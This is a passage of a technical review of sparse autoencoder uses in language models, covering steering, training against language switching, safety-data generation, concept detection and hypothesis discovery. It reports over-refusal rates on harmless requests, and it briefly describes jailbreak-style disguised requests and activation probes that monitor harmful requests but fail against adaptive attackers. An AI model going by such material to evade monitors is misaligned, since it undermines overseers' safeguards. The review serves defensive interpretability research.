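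This shows what SAE steering can do for a concept that has a well-matched feature. Someone who starts from a concept may not find such a feature, but they can name any concept in a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions, but they accept that it matters for most practical purposes.

### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

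Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with better labels also steer better. If they do, one could choose an SAE by its label score. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five types at six levels of L0, from about 50 to 820, on each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-3B). For each SAE, they measured how well labels predicted when features were active, and how well 100 of its features steered on the AxBench scale.

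They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of SAEs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and disappeared among the densest.

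The group also proposed a new way to select features. For each one, it measures how much raising the feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token:

change in confidence = log(top probability after) − log(top probability before)

If the top probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8, its natural log rises by 0.69. Features with large changes in either direction are candidates for steering, regardless of which token has the top probability.

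| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but that figure is the difference between two percentage gains over unselected features. The new scores are 13% to 41% higher when compared directly. They may also be somewhat inflated, because the group tried several subsets of high-ranking features and kept the best one for each SAE.

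Among the selected features, τ fell to 0.08, not distinguishable from zero. An SAE's label score therefore helps little in predicting how well its best features steer. The study compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether clearly labelled features steer better than others in the same SAE. It also tested only methods that use an SAE.

### Steering with many features

A concept may be spread over several features, especially after feature splitting, so some methods steer with hundreds at once. They add the directions of features that are more active on texts with the desired property and subtract those of features that are less active, each scaled by its average activation. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that steering success first rose as more features were added, then levelled off or fell.

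One method takes the top-ranked features and adds lower-ranked ones with similar decoder directions, since these may be fragments of the same concept. It gives the added features less weight the less similar they are to the top-ranked ones. This improved four existing selection methods on every task, though usually by less than two percentage points.

Liu and colleagues' comparison with steering vectors made without an SAE is more informative. They tested two such vectors, the average difference between activations on positive and negative examples and the direction of a linear probe. On Llama 2 7B, unsteered text passed the detoxification test 62.8% of the time. The two baselines raised the pass rate to 67.9% and 71.4%, and the SAE methods raised it to between 72.3% and 85.3%. SAE methods also scored higher in most other cases. The exception was a Gemma 2 2B task in which the prompt conflicts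 with the model's stored knowledge. The average difference scored 60.3% there, and the best SAE method scored 60.1%. The experiments did not include prompting or fine-tuning, the two strongest methods in AxBench.

The effects of steering at several layers may not simply add up, because each layer's activation carries forward much of the previous one. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations of four layers in Pythia-1.4B with SAE reconstructions. The combined damage to the model's predictions differed greatly from the sum of the damage from replacing each layer alone. The effects added up more predictably when each later SAE was trained only on the part of the activation that a linear formula could not predict from the earlier layer, provided that enough features were active. Anyone changing several layers should therefore test the changes together.

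### Partial suppression

Steering can also remove a concept, but setting its feature to zero removes whatever else the feature contributes too. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared zeroing with partial suppression, which only weakens the feature, in Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1. It used the models' own neurons as the baseline without an SAE.

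Partially suppressing SAE features gave more precise control over concepts than partially suppressing neurons. The group's new method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities, suppresses a feature based on the distribution of its activations when a given concept is present. It removed concepts effectively and raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, less than the other methods tested.

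### Transferring features between languages

Models often solve a problem in English but fail on the same problem in a language with less training data. In August 2026, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, tried to narrow this gap by steering. For English and Korean, for example, the method works as follows:

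1. Collect problems that the model solves in English but gets wrong in Korean.
2. Record the strongest feature at every token of both answers, and keep features that appear in the English answers but never in the Korean ones.
3. Rank these features by how many answers they appear in, and drop the top half, which tend to reflect general writing patterns. Drop the rarest tenth as well.
4. While the model answers in Korean, raise each remaining feature in proportion to how much more active it is in correct English answers than in correct Korean ones.

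The group tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and psychology questions, with English or Spanish as the source language and Thai, Korean, Vietnamese or Swahili as the target. Steering raised accuracy in all 40 combinations, though many gains were small. The model mostly kept answering in the target language. The table shows the percentage of 311 mathematics problems that Gemma 2 9B solved with features from English. Its accuracy in English was 56.9%.

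| Steering | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Selected features | 49.2 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Random features | 47.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 |

For Thai, the gain is three more problems solved, and for Vietnamese, random features did slightly better than the selected ones. The best evidence comes from Korean. Suppressing the features selected for Korean also lowered accuracy in English to 50.2%, compared with 55.1% when random features were suppressed, so the model seems to use them when it reasons in English. Most of these features were active in both Korean and English, which fits the idea that they represent shared concepts that Korean text activates more weakly than English text does.

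The method picks features using the answers to the same benchmark problems it is tested on, so the gains may shrink on new problems. Steering with the SAE beat the unsteered model, but the main results don't compare it with a stronger baseline, such as translating the question into English first.

### Training against unwanted language switching

Steering has to run every time the model is used. *Qwen-Scope* also uses features to change the model permanently. The first problem it addresses is answers that switch to the wrong language. This happens in fewer than 1% of answers, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does little to prevent it because the training examples show only what the model should write.

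The team found that the raw score of a Chinese-language feature rises over the tokens before an unwanted switch to Chinese. Subtracting the feature's direction just before the switch made switches rarer, while subtracting that of another language had almost no effect. The training method, SASFT, therefore penalises the feature on text in other languages:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × max(0, raw score − usual raw score)

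The penalty is a sum over all the features for the unwanted language. Suppose a Chinese feature usually has a raw score of −2 on Korean text. A score of −0.5 adds 1.5 to the penalty, and a score of −3 adds nothing. The feature's value in z is zero in both cases, so using raw scores lets training push the feature down before it becomes active.

The baselines were SFT alone, SFT followed by the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and SFT with a different penalty. The table shows the percentage of answers with an unwanted switch after training on 210,000 examples.

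| Method | 1.7B, Chinese | 1.7B, Russian | 1.7B, Korean | 8B, Chinese | 8B, Russian | 8B, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| SFT + GRPO | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| SFT + other penalty | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| SASFT | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With 110,000 examples, SASFT beat every baseline in five of six cases. The exception was switches to Russian in the 8B model, where GRPO was slightly better (0.06% against 0.07% for SASFT). SASFT's narrowest lead was on switches to Chinese, the most common kind, in the 8B model. Its effect on general ability was mixed, with the 8B model's benchmark scores ranging from 2.9 percentage points lower to 2.4 points higher than with SFT.

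### Creating negative examples for reinforcement learning

Models occasionally get stuck repeating the same text. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question and learns from their rewards. If endless repetition almost never appears in those answers, the model has little chance to learn to avoid it.

*Qwen-Scope* found repetition features by comparing activations at a token's first and last occurrences in a repetitive answer, then picking the features whose activations rose most. Raising these features caused repetition in normal answers, and suppressing them reduced it in repetitive ones. But they were also active when a user had asked the model to repeat a question, so a penalty like the one in SASFT could have damaged the model's ability to repeat text on request.

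The team instead steered the model into repeating itself. For each question, the model wrote a group of answers, all normally except the last, which it wrote with the repetition features raised. The training method, a version of DAPO, compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If seven normal answers earn a reward of 1 and the repetitive one earns 0, the average is 0.875, so training makes the repetitive text much less likely and the others slightly more likely.

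The baseline, the same reinforcement learning without the steered answer, reduced repetition only modestly in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters. With steered answers, repetition fell quickly to a very low level in all three. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Scores on grade-school mathematics in several languages improved by 2.3 to 5.8 points over the model before reinforcement learning, while the 8B model lost 2.1 points on instruction following.

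This is strong evidence that such negative examples help, but weaker evidence that making them requires an SAE, because the team did not compare steered answers with repetitive text produced more simply, such as by copying a sentence many times.

An earlier attempt to steer the model towards better answers failed. Steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning, and it risked teaching the model to write unnaturally. Bad examples are easier to produce this way because awkward writing in them does no harm.

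### Writing safety data for missing features

Developers train models on examples of harmful requests to refuse and harmless ones to answer, but any such collection misses unusual cases. The *Qwen-Scope* team used features to look for the gaps, with Qwen3-8B and an SAE on layer 30:

1. A judging model reads the features' labels and picks those relevant to safety.
2. The team runs existing safety examples through the SAE and lists the relevant features that none of them activates.
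3. A language model writes a request from each missing feature's label, along with disguised versions that resemble attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It then writes a refusal or a normal answer, depending on whether the request is harmful.
4. The team keeps only requests that activate the intended feature.

The resulting data activated 99.74% of the target features, which was almost guaranteed because examples were kept only if they activated target features. The better test is how a model behaves after training on the data. All the models in the table also trained on 50,000 general examples. Accuracy is the average success rate on harmful and harmless requests.

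| Safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing + 4,000 written without target features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing + 4,000 written for missing features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With the same number of examples, the feature-based data beat both baselines that didn't use an SAE and did nearly as well as 120,000 existing examples. The whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests. The model answered slightly more harmful requests than either baseline of the same size.

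### Choosing instruction-tuning data

Features can also select from existing data. In November 2026, Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, used them to pick 100 examples from large collections that teach models to follow instructions. They ran each collection through Gemma 3 12B and a Gemma Scope 2 SAE, and scored every feature by

importance = average activation × length of decoder direction / entropy of its nonzero activations

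A feature whose strength varies more has higher entropy, so the formula ranks strong, steady features higher. They took the top four features, added a random one for variety, and chose the 100 examples where these five had the highest average activation at the last token.

They then trained two other models on the chosen examples. The baselines without an SAE were 100 random examples, the full collection, and two existing selection methods, GRAPE and S2L. GRAPE favors examples to which the model already assigns high probability, and S2L selects examples based on how a small model's errors change during training. The table shows how often a judging model rated the trained model's answers above reference answers, and the average score on a set of standard benchmarks.

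| Training examples | Llama 3.1 8B, preferred | Llama 3.1 8B, benchmarks | Qwen3 8B, preferred | Qwen3 8B, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 0.31% | 26.85 | 12.16% | 42.58 |
| 100 random | 0.00% | 24.13 | 12.00% | 40.80 |
| 100 from GRAPE | 0.28% | 23.85 | 15.60% | 41.10 |
| 100 from S2L | 0.55% | 23.99 | 14.77% | 41.07 |
| 100 from features | 0.95% | 23.70 | 13.66% | 41.17 |

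The SAE did not clearly beat the other selection methods. It led on preferences for Llama, but only by 0.95%, or about three of the 300 test questions. For Qwen, it beat random choice but trailed both GRAPE and S2L on preferences. It was faster than GRAPE, taking about 6.5 hours to process one collection of 200,000 examples, compared with about 14.5.

It is also hard to tell from the selected features what makes an example useful. The same four features ranked highest for both collections, and three of them, according to their labels, were about the possessive "'s" and numbers after quotation marks. Only one of the four had both a label and recorded example texts, and those texts did not fully match the label.

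## Detecting a known concept in text

Some tasks start with a known concept. For example, a company may want to know whether a message is toxic, contains personal data or asks for help with a crime. An SAE feature for the concept could detect it, but simpler classifiers can too.

### Two kinds of classifier

The usual baseline is a linear probe, which computes a score from the activation x:

score = w · x + b

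Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. An SAE classifier instead runs x through the encoder and is trained on the k features whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept. If k is 1, the feature itself can be the detector. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, this detector is also a linear score with a cutoff, but its direction comes from training the SAE to reconstruct activations, not from labels.

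An SAE classifier has less information than a linear probe on the original activation. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction holds strictly less information than the activation. The feature values can't add any, because the encoder computes them from the activation, and setting most of them to zero can lose some. For example, if a feature with a threshold of 0.5 has a raw score of 0.4 on toxic texts and 0.1 on clean ones, its value is zero on both, but a linear probe can still use the difference.

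Researchers nevertheless had reason to expect SAEs to work well. A linear probe has thousands of weights and may learn accidental patterns from a small training set. A classifier limited to a few meaningful SAE features might avoid this.

With plenty of labels, linear probes detect known concepts clearly better than SAEs do. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, linear probes detected the 4,096 most frequent planted features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. But the probes were trained on two million activations with perfect labels, so this result doesn't show what happens when labels are scarce or wrong.

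### A comparison on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested such conditions on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising basketball players' names, front-page headlines and happy tweets. They used Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text and Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million features. The baselines were logistic regression (a linear probe) and four other standard classifiers.

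With many SAEs to choose from, one will beat the baselines on some test by luck. For each task, the group therefore picked the method that did best on validation data, then evaluated it on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE classifiers added. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random text with the concept a higher score than a random text without it.

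With up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The group then made the tasks harder in three ways:

- They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of examples with the concept from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this also corrupted the validation data, they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE classifier that used 128 features.

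The SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting.

They also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in their French translations. It never activated on the French phrase.

An earlier Anthropic experiment found a slight advantage for SAE classifiers that used each feature's highest value in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, then added a stronger baseline, an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The table shows how often the SAE classifier did better.

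| SAE classifier uses | Baseline uses | SAE ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever of these did better in validation | Last token or attention probe, chosen the same way | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain therefore came from reading the whole text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising SAE results disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

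The study used SAEs from 2024, and later designs have not clearly changed the result. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) introduced the MF-SAE, which beat the existing SAEs it was compared with on SAEBench's sparse probing tasks but improved on them only marginally on the 113 tasks.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). They expected classifiers that used only a few features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

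The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests with jailbreaks added, and some only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single features could not fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features fitted the training data well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which was the opposite of what the group had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

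To see how much information the SAEs had lost, the group trained linear probes on the reconstructions. On familiar test prompts, their AUROC was only 0.0018 lower than that of a probe on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, where the classifier had to generalise, it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with SAEs adapted to chat. The group could not tell whether the SAEs had learned the relevant concepts badly or whether harmful intent is not a combination of a few basic concepts.

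The linear probe was nearly perfect, so the SAE could at best have tied with it on this task. But the SAE helped the group find a flaw in the probe's training data. One of the features that best separated the two classes was for question marks, because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. A classifier could therefore have detected question marks instead of harmful intent. The group removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in data where human-written texts tended to end in a space and AI-written ones in a full stop, but they could also find it with logistic regression.

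These results, together with other groups' negative findings on steering and on removing knowledge, led the DeepMind team to give fundamental SAE research lower priority. The team still expected SAEs to help in debugging unexplained behaviour. Its priorities were the same when it released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. That month, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider move from fully reverse-engineering models towards methods that make measurable progress on practical problems.

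Linear probes and similar classifiers became one such method. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on raw activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because the monitored model already computes the activations. Sending the 8% of prompts with uncertain scores to Flash lowered the error further. The work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini users' requests. However, probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, and even the improved designs did little against attackers who adapt to them.

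### A toxicity detector that works across languages

*Qwen-Scope* reports one of the simplest SAE classifiers, which detects toxic text without training any weights beyond the SAE's own. For each of 13 languages, the team had 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples for choosing features, and 1,000 more for testing. They ranked the features in each layer by

difference = share of toxic texts that activate the feature − share of clean texts that activate it

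and kept up to ten of the highest-ranked. The detector calls a text toxic if any of these features is active on any token.

Two features can be enough for a rule that flags a text when any of its features is active. Suppose each feature is active on 3% of clean texts, while one is active on 60% of toxic texts and the other on 50%, independently of each other. Together they catch 80% of the toxic texts and wrongly flag about 6% of the clean ones. Each additional feature can catch more toxic texts but also adds false alarms.

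On English, the detector scored an F1 above 0.90 at the best layer in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and using more than a few features helped little. The team chose that layer using the test results, which may inflate the score slightly. Picking the layer whose top feature had the largest difference usually worked almost as well and requires no test data. When the team chose features using only a tenth of the examples, the detector kept about 99% of its performance on average over the 13 languages.

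The features chosen on English text also worked well on Russian and French, but less well on Arabic and Chinese and worst on Amharic. Transfer was better with the larger model. The features chosen separately for each language overlapped most in the middle layers and between related languages, so the model seems to represent toxicity partly in a way shared across languages and partly in a way specific to each. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) also tested transfer on five languages from the same collection. Classifiers trained on the target language consistently did best, and those trained on English did moderately worse.

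*Qwen-Scope* gives no linear-probe result for these texts, so its scores show that the detector works but not that the SAE improves on a simpler method. The 2025 transfer study included a baseline without an SAE, but it used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against attributing the disagreement with Kantamneni and colleagues to this alone, because the studies also used different classifiers and selected features differently.

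Half of *Qwen-Scope*'s test texts were toxic, a far larger share than in most real traffic. A detector with 0.90 precision and recall on such a test flags 10% of clean texts. If 100 of 10,000 messages were toxic, it would flag 90 toxic messages and 990 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged messages would be toxic. Any classifier with the same error rates has this problem, but a rule that responds to a single token is also likely to raise more false alarms on longer texts.

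### Personal data in customer messages

The strongest positive result comes from a detector in commercial use. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (Nguyen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the team could train the detector only on artificial messages, although it had to work on real ones. A separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message, and a classifier uses the model's SAE features to label every token.

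The team compared this classifier with several others trained on the same artificial data. On real messages, it found more of the personal data than classifiers that used raw activations, including attention probes. DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, found as many items as the team's classifier when the boundaries had to be exactly right, and more when finding at least half of an item was enough.

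The system was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompting large models that performed about as well. Using Llama's activations gave an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting Llama to find the data. Neither result is evidence for SAEs in particular. Goodfire notes that classifiers on raw activations have the same cost advantage, and the F1 scores compare reading a model's activations with reading its answers.

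The advantage over raw activations is more relevant, and it contradicts most earlier work. Goodfire suggests several explanations, including a larger difference between training and real data, a smaller SAE with less feature splitting, labels on single tokens instead of whole texts, and Llama's limited training in Japanese. In a further test on artificial messages, the SAE classifier did better on Japanese and mixed text but not on English alone.

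The SAE classifier also did better when some training labels were wrong, even in English, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues found no such benefit. This may be partly because nearly all of Goodfire's tests with wrong labels used random forests, which split the data on one number at a time. That suits SAE features better than the residual stream, whose individual numbers have no special meaning. The type of classifier is less likely to explain the result on real messages, because the main comparison used the best classifier for each method.

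Deng, Goodfire's head of product, attributed much of the success to noisy data in a 2026 interview on Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Deng said Goodfire had often found that classifiers on raw activations did better when the data was good, including for detecting hallucinations and harmful intent.

### When to use a feature as a detector

Someone who has labelled examples should train a linear probe first, and an attention probe as well if the evidence could be anywhere in a long text. An SAE feature is worth using if it performs nearly as well as these probes on the kind of text the detector will be used on, and if its readability or its performance with little data makes up for any remaining gap.

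The best argument for using features to detect a concept is that a reviewer can trace each alarm to a feature and a token, and may notice, for example, that the detector relies on punctuation. But each feature's label needs checking. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' features identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

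When very few labelled examples are available, a feature with a suitable published label can serve as a first detector, and the examples can be used to test it. The 113-task study gives no reason to expect the feature to beat a probe, even with only a handful of examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes another simple baseline for this situation, which checks whether an activation is more similar to the average positive example or the average negative one.

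A feature's label is weak evidence of which languages the feature covers. The toxicity features worked in several languages and the "living room" feature did not, so a detector needs testing in every language it will run in. If it fails in one, a small set of examples in that language may be enough to choose better features.

Detecting a concept with an SAE feature takes less compute than prompting a large model, but no less than using a linear probe. Goodfire's encoder has 32,768 features and takes activations of 4,096 numbers, so it needs about 134 million multiplications per token, while a linear probe needs 4,096. The encoder adds less than 2% to the compute needed to run an 8-billion-parameter model just for detection, but it is a much larger share of the added compute if the activations are already available. With a JumpReLU SAE, most of the encoder's work can be avoided by computing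 only the chosen features, each of which takes as much compute as one linear probe. With a TopK SAE, every feature has to be scored to determine which ones are active.

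## Searching and analysing collections of text

A toxicity detector starts with a concept and looks for texts that contain it. Someone with a large collection of texts often needs to do the reverse and find out which concepts the texts contain. A publisher, for example, may know which headlines readers clicked on but not what those headlines have in common. An SAE trained on the collection supplies a long list of candidate concepts that nobody had to think of first.

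### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that this difference explains why the evidence on SAEs conflicts. SAEs have mostly done worse than simpler methods when the concept is an input to the task, as in detection and steering, but have done well when the concept is the output, as in finding out what predicts clicks. By "unknown", they mean only that the analyst can't say in advance which concept answers the question. For example, an analyst who is familiar with surprise may not know that it predicts clicks.

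The group gives two main reasons. First, once someone has named a concept, there are many good ways to act on it, such as a prompt or a classifier, but these methods don't produce a list of concepts to consider. Second, mistakes matter less in discovery. A feature that misses half of all surprising headlines is a poor detector, but once it has suggested the idea, the analyst can have a language model mark every headline for surprise and test the idea without the SAE.

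The division between known and unknown concepts fits the two largest negative studies, AxBench on steering and the 113-task comparison on detection, but it fits other results less well. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that results with known concepts are improving, citing Arad and colleagues' steering and Goodfire's detector for personal data. *Qwen-Scope*'s training penalty against language switching is another success with a concept chosen in advance. Swift and Psounis instead let an SAE pick out whatever features ranked highest in a collection of training examples, and the examples it chose were not clearly better than those from other methods. So besides the concept being unknown, the SAE's suggestions must be easy to check, as they are when every text comes with a recorded outcome.

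The five researchers who wrote the position paper also produced its best evidence. They had earlier developed the method for generating hypotheses that is one of its two main examples.

### Generating hypotheses from features

That method is HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, designed for collections in which every text has an outcome, such as a click rate, a star rating or the speaker's party. It works as follows:

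1. Turn each text into an embedding and train a small TopK SAE on the embeddings, as O'Neill and colleagues did with abstracts. About a thousand features can be enough, since they only need to cover one collection.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from all the feature values, with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. Adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features have a nonzero coefficient.
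3. For each of these features, show GPT-4o ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask for a concept that only the first ten contain. Do this three times and keep the label with the best F1 score on 200 sampled texts.
4. Have GPT-4o-mini mark which held-out texts contain each labelled concept, and run a new regression of the outcome on these marks. A hypothesis counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by the 20 hypotheses.

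The last step tests the labels, not the features, so a predictive feature with a bad label should fail. Movva and colleagues derive how much a bad label can cost. Let a concept's separation be the average outcome of texts that contain it minus the average outcome of texts that don't, ignoring the sign, and define a feature's separation in the same way. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

difference in separation ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts without the concept, share on which the feature is inactive)

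where precision and recall measure how well the label matches the feature. Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.20, both shares are 0.95, and precision and recall are both 0.9. The difference is then at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so the label must have a separation of at least 0.095. If precision were only 0.75, the limit would be 0.26 and the label might predict nothing. The significant hypotheses about headlines had separations between 0.09 and 0.26, so only very accurate labels would carry a guarantee. The formula explains why accurate labels help, but it can't replace the held-out test.

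The group used three collections. One consisted of pairs of headlines for the same article from the website Upworthy, which had shown readers one or the other at random. The second was restaurant reviews from Yelp, and the third was speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07. There were three rivals:

- BERTopic groups the embeddings into topics and has a language model name them.
- NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its units.
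- HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses directly.

The table shows how many of each method's 20 hypotheses were significant. The numbers in brackets measure how well all 20 together predicted the outcome, using AUROC for headlines and speeches and the share of variance explained for reviews.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 | Cost on speeches |
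|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 | $11.02 |

To limit costs, the group gave NLParam and HypoGeniC at most 20,000 training texts, compared with 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews for HypotheSAEs. The headlines are the fairest comparison because every method used the whole training set, and HypotheSAEs had its largest lead there. Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked did better, while headlines that asked the reader a question or told a story about helping a community did worse.

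Several significant hypotheses can express the same idea. Six of the 15 for restaurant reviews are about bad service or rude staff. HypoGeniC predicted the ratings slightly better, but partly with hypotheses such as disappointment with the overall experience, which nearly restates a low rating.

The group also ran a test with known answers. They labelled Wikipedia articles 1 if they belonged to any of five topics and 0 otherwise, then checked whether each method could recover the topics. HypotheSAEs found two exactly, "hurricanes or tropical storms" and episodes of *The Simpsons*. For the other three, it found related topics that were too broad or too narrow. Its average F1 was 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for the other two methods. On bills from Congress, the scores were closer, with 0.67 for HypotheSAEs and 0.65 for BERTopic. Someone who mainly wants to know the topics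 of a collection may therefore need only a topic model.

Other researchers had already analysed the headlines and speeches closely, so the group could check whether its findings were new. A well-known study had listed 300 short phrases that mark a speaker as a Republican or a Democrat. Counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run raised the AUROC to 0.74, and 28 of them stayed significant when the regression included the phrases. The hypotheses were also easier to understand than the phrases. For example, the phrase "oil companies" pointed to Democrats, and the matching hypothesis explained that the speeches criticised oil companies.

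This is good evidence that SAE features can suggest ideas that hold up on new text, but weaker evidence that an SAE is the best way to get such ideas today. The competing methods that relied on a language model used GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and their main limitation was that they could consider only a few examples at a time. Newer models may do better when asked directly.

### Chance findings

An SAE has so many features that some will match any outcome by chance. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives an example with 10,000 features, of which 100 really differ between two groups of texts. Testing each feature at the usual 5% level finds at best all 100. But it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 features, so about 83% of the 595 findings are false.

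One remedy is to choose the features on some texts and test them on others, as HypotheSAEs does. Suppose that none of an SAE's 1,000 features is related to the outcome. On average, 2.5 of them will still have a p-value below 0.0025 in the training texts by chance, and the regression will tend to select those. A second test on the same texts would wrongly confirm them. On new texts, the chance that any of the 20 selected features has a p-value below 0.0025 is at most 5%.

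The held-out texts must not appear in the rest of the data. Upworthy had used some headlines in several experiments, so splitting the experiments at random would have put the same headline in both sets. Movva and colleagues made sure that no headline appeared in both.

The other remedy is to test every feature on the same texts with a stricter threshold. This suits experiments with only a few hundred texts, where holding out a large share would leave too few to work with. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 10,000 features a p-value has to be below 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but misses many real ones. Carlson's procedure instead limits the chance of *k* or more false findings to 5%, where the analyst chooses *k*. It also estimates how the features' test results vary together, which makes it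 less strict than Bonferroni. Carlson proves that it still works for large samples when there are far more features than texts, provided *k* is small.

In a draft revised in November 2026, Carlson used an SAE already trained on a Gemma model to analyse written answers and emails from four economics experiments. Carlson recorded whether each feature was active anywhere in a text, then tested which features differed between the treatment and control groups.

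| What the treatment group received | Texts | Features tested | Findings, k = 1 | Findings, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| A news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| A tweet by someone who had first read an article | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Access to ChatGPT for writing an email | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

With *k* = 5, there is at most a 5% chance of five or more false findings, so at least 13 of the 17 in the second row are probably real. In the first experiment, people read that pent-up demand from the pandemic had caused inflation. The original researchers had sorted the answers by hand into 16 categories and found many more mentions of pent-up demand and fewer of an energy crisis. The SAE reproduced the first result, but instead of the second it showed fewer mentions of the war in Ukraine and of other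 countries in general. It also showed more talk of greed and of President Biden, which the 16 categories did not cover. In the fourth experiment, ChatGPT made the emails more reassuring, less informal and much more likely to contain "I hope this email finds you well".

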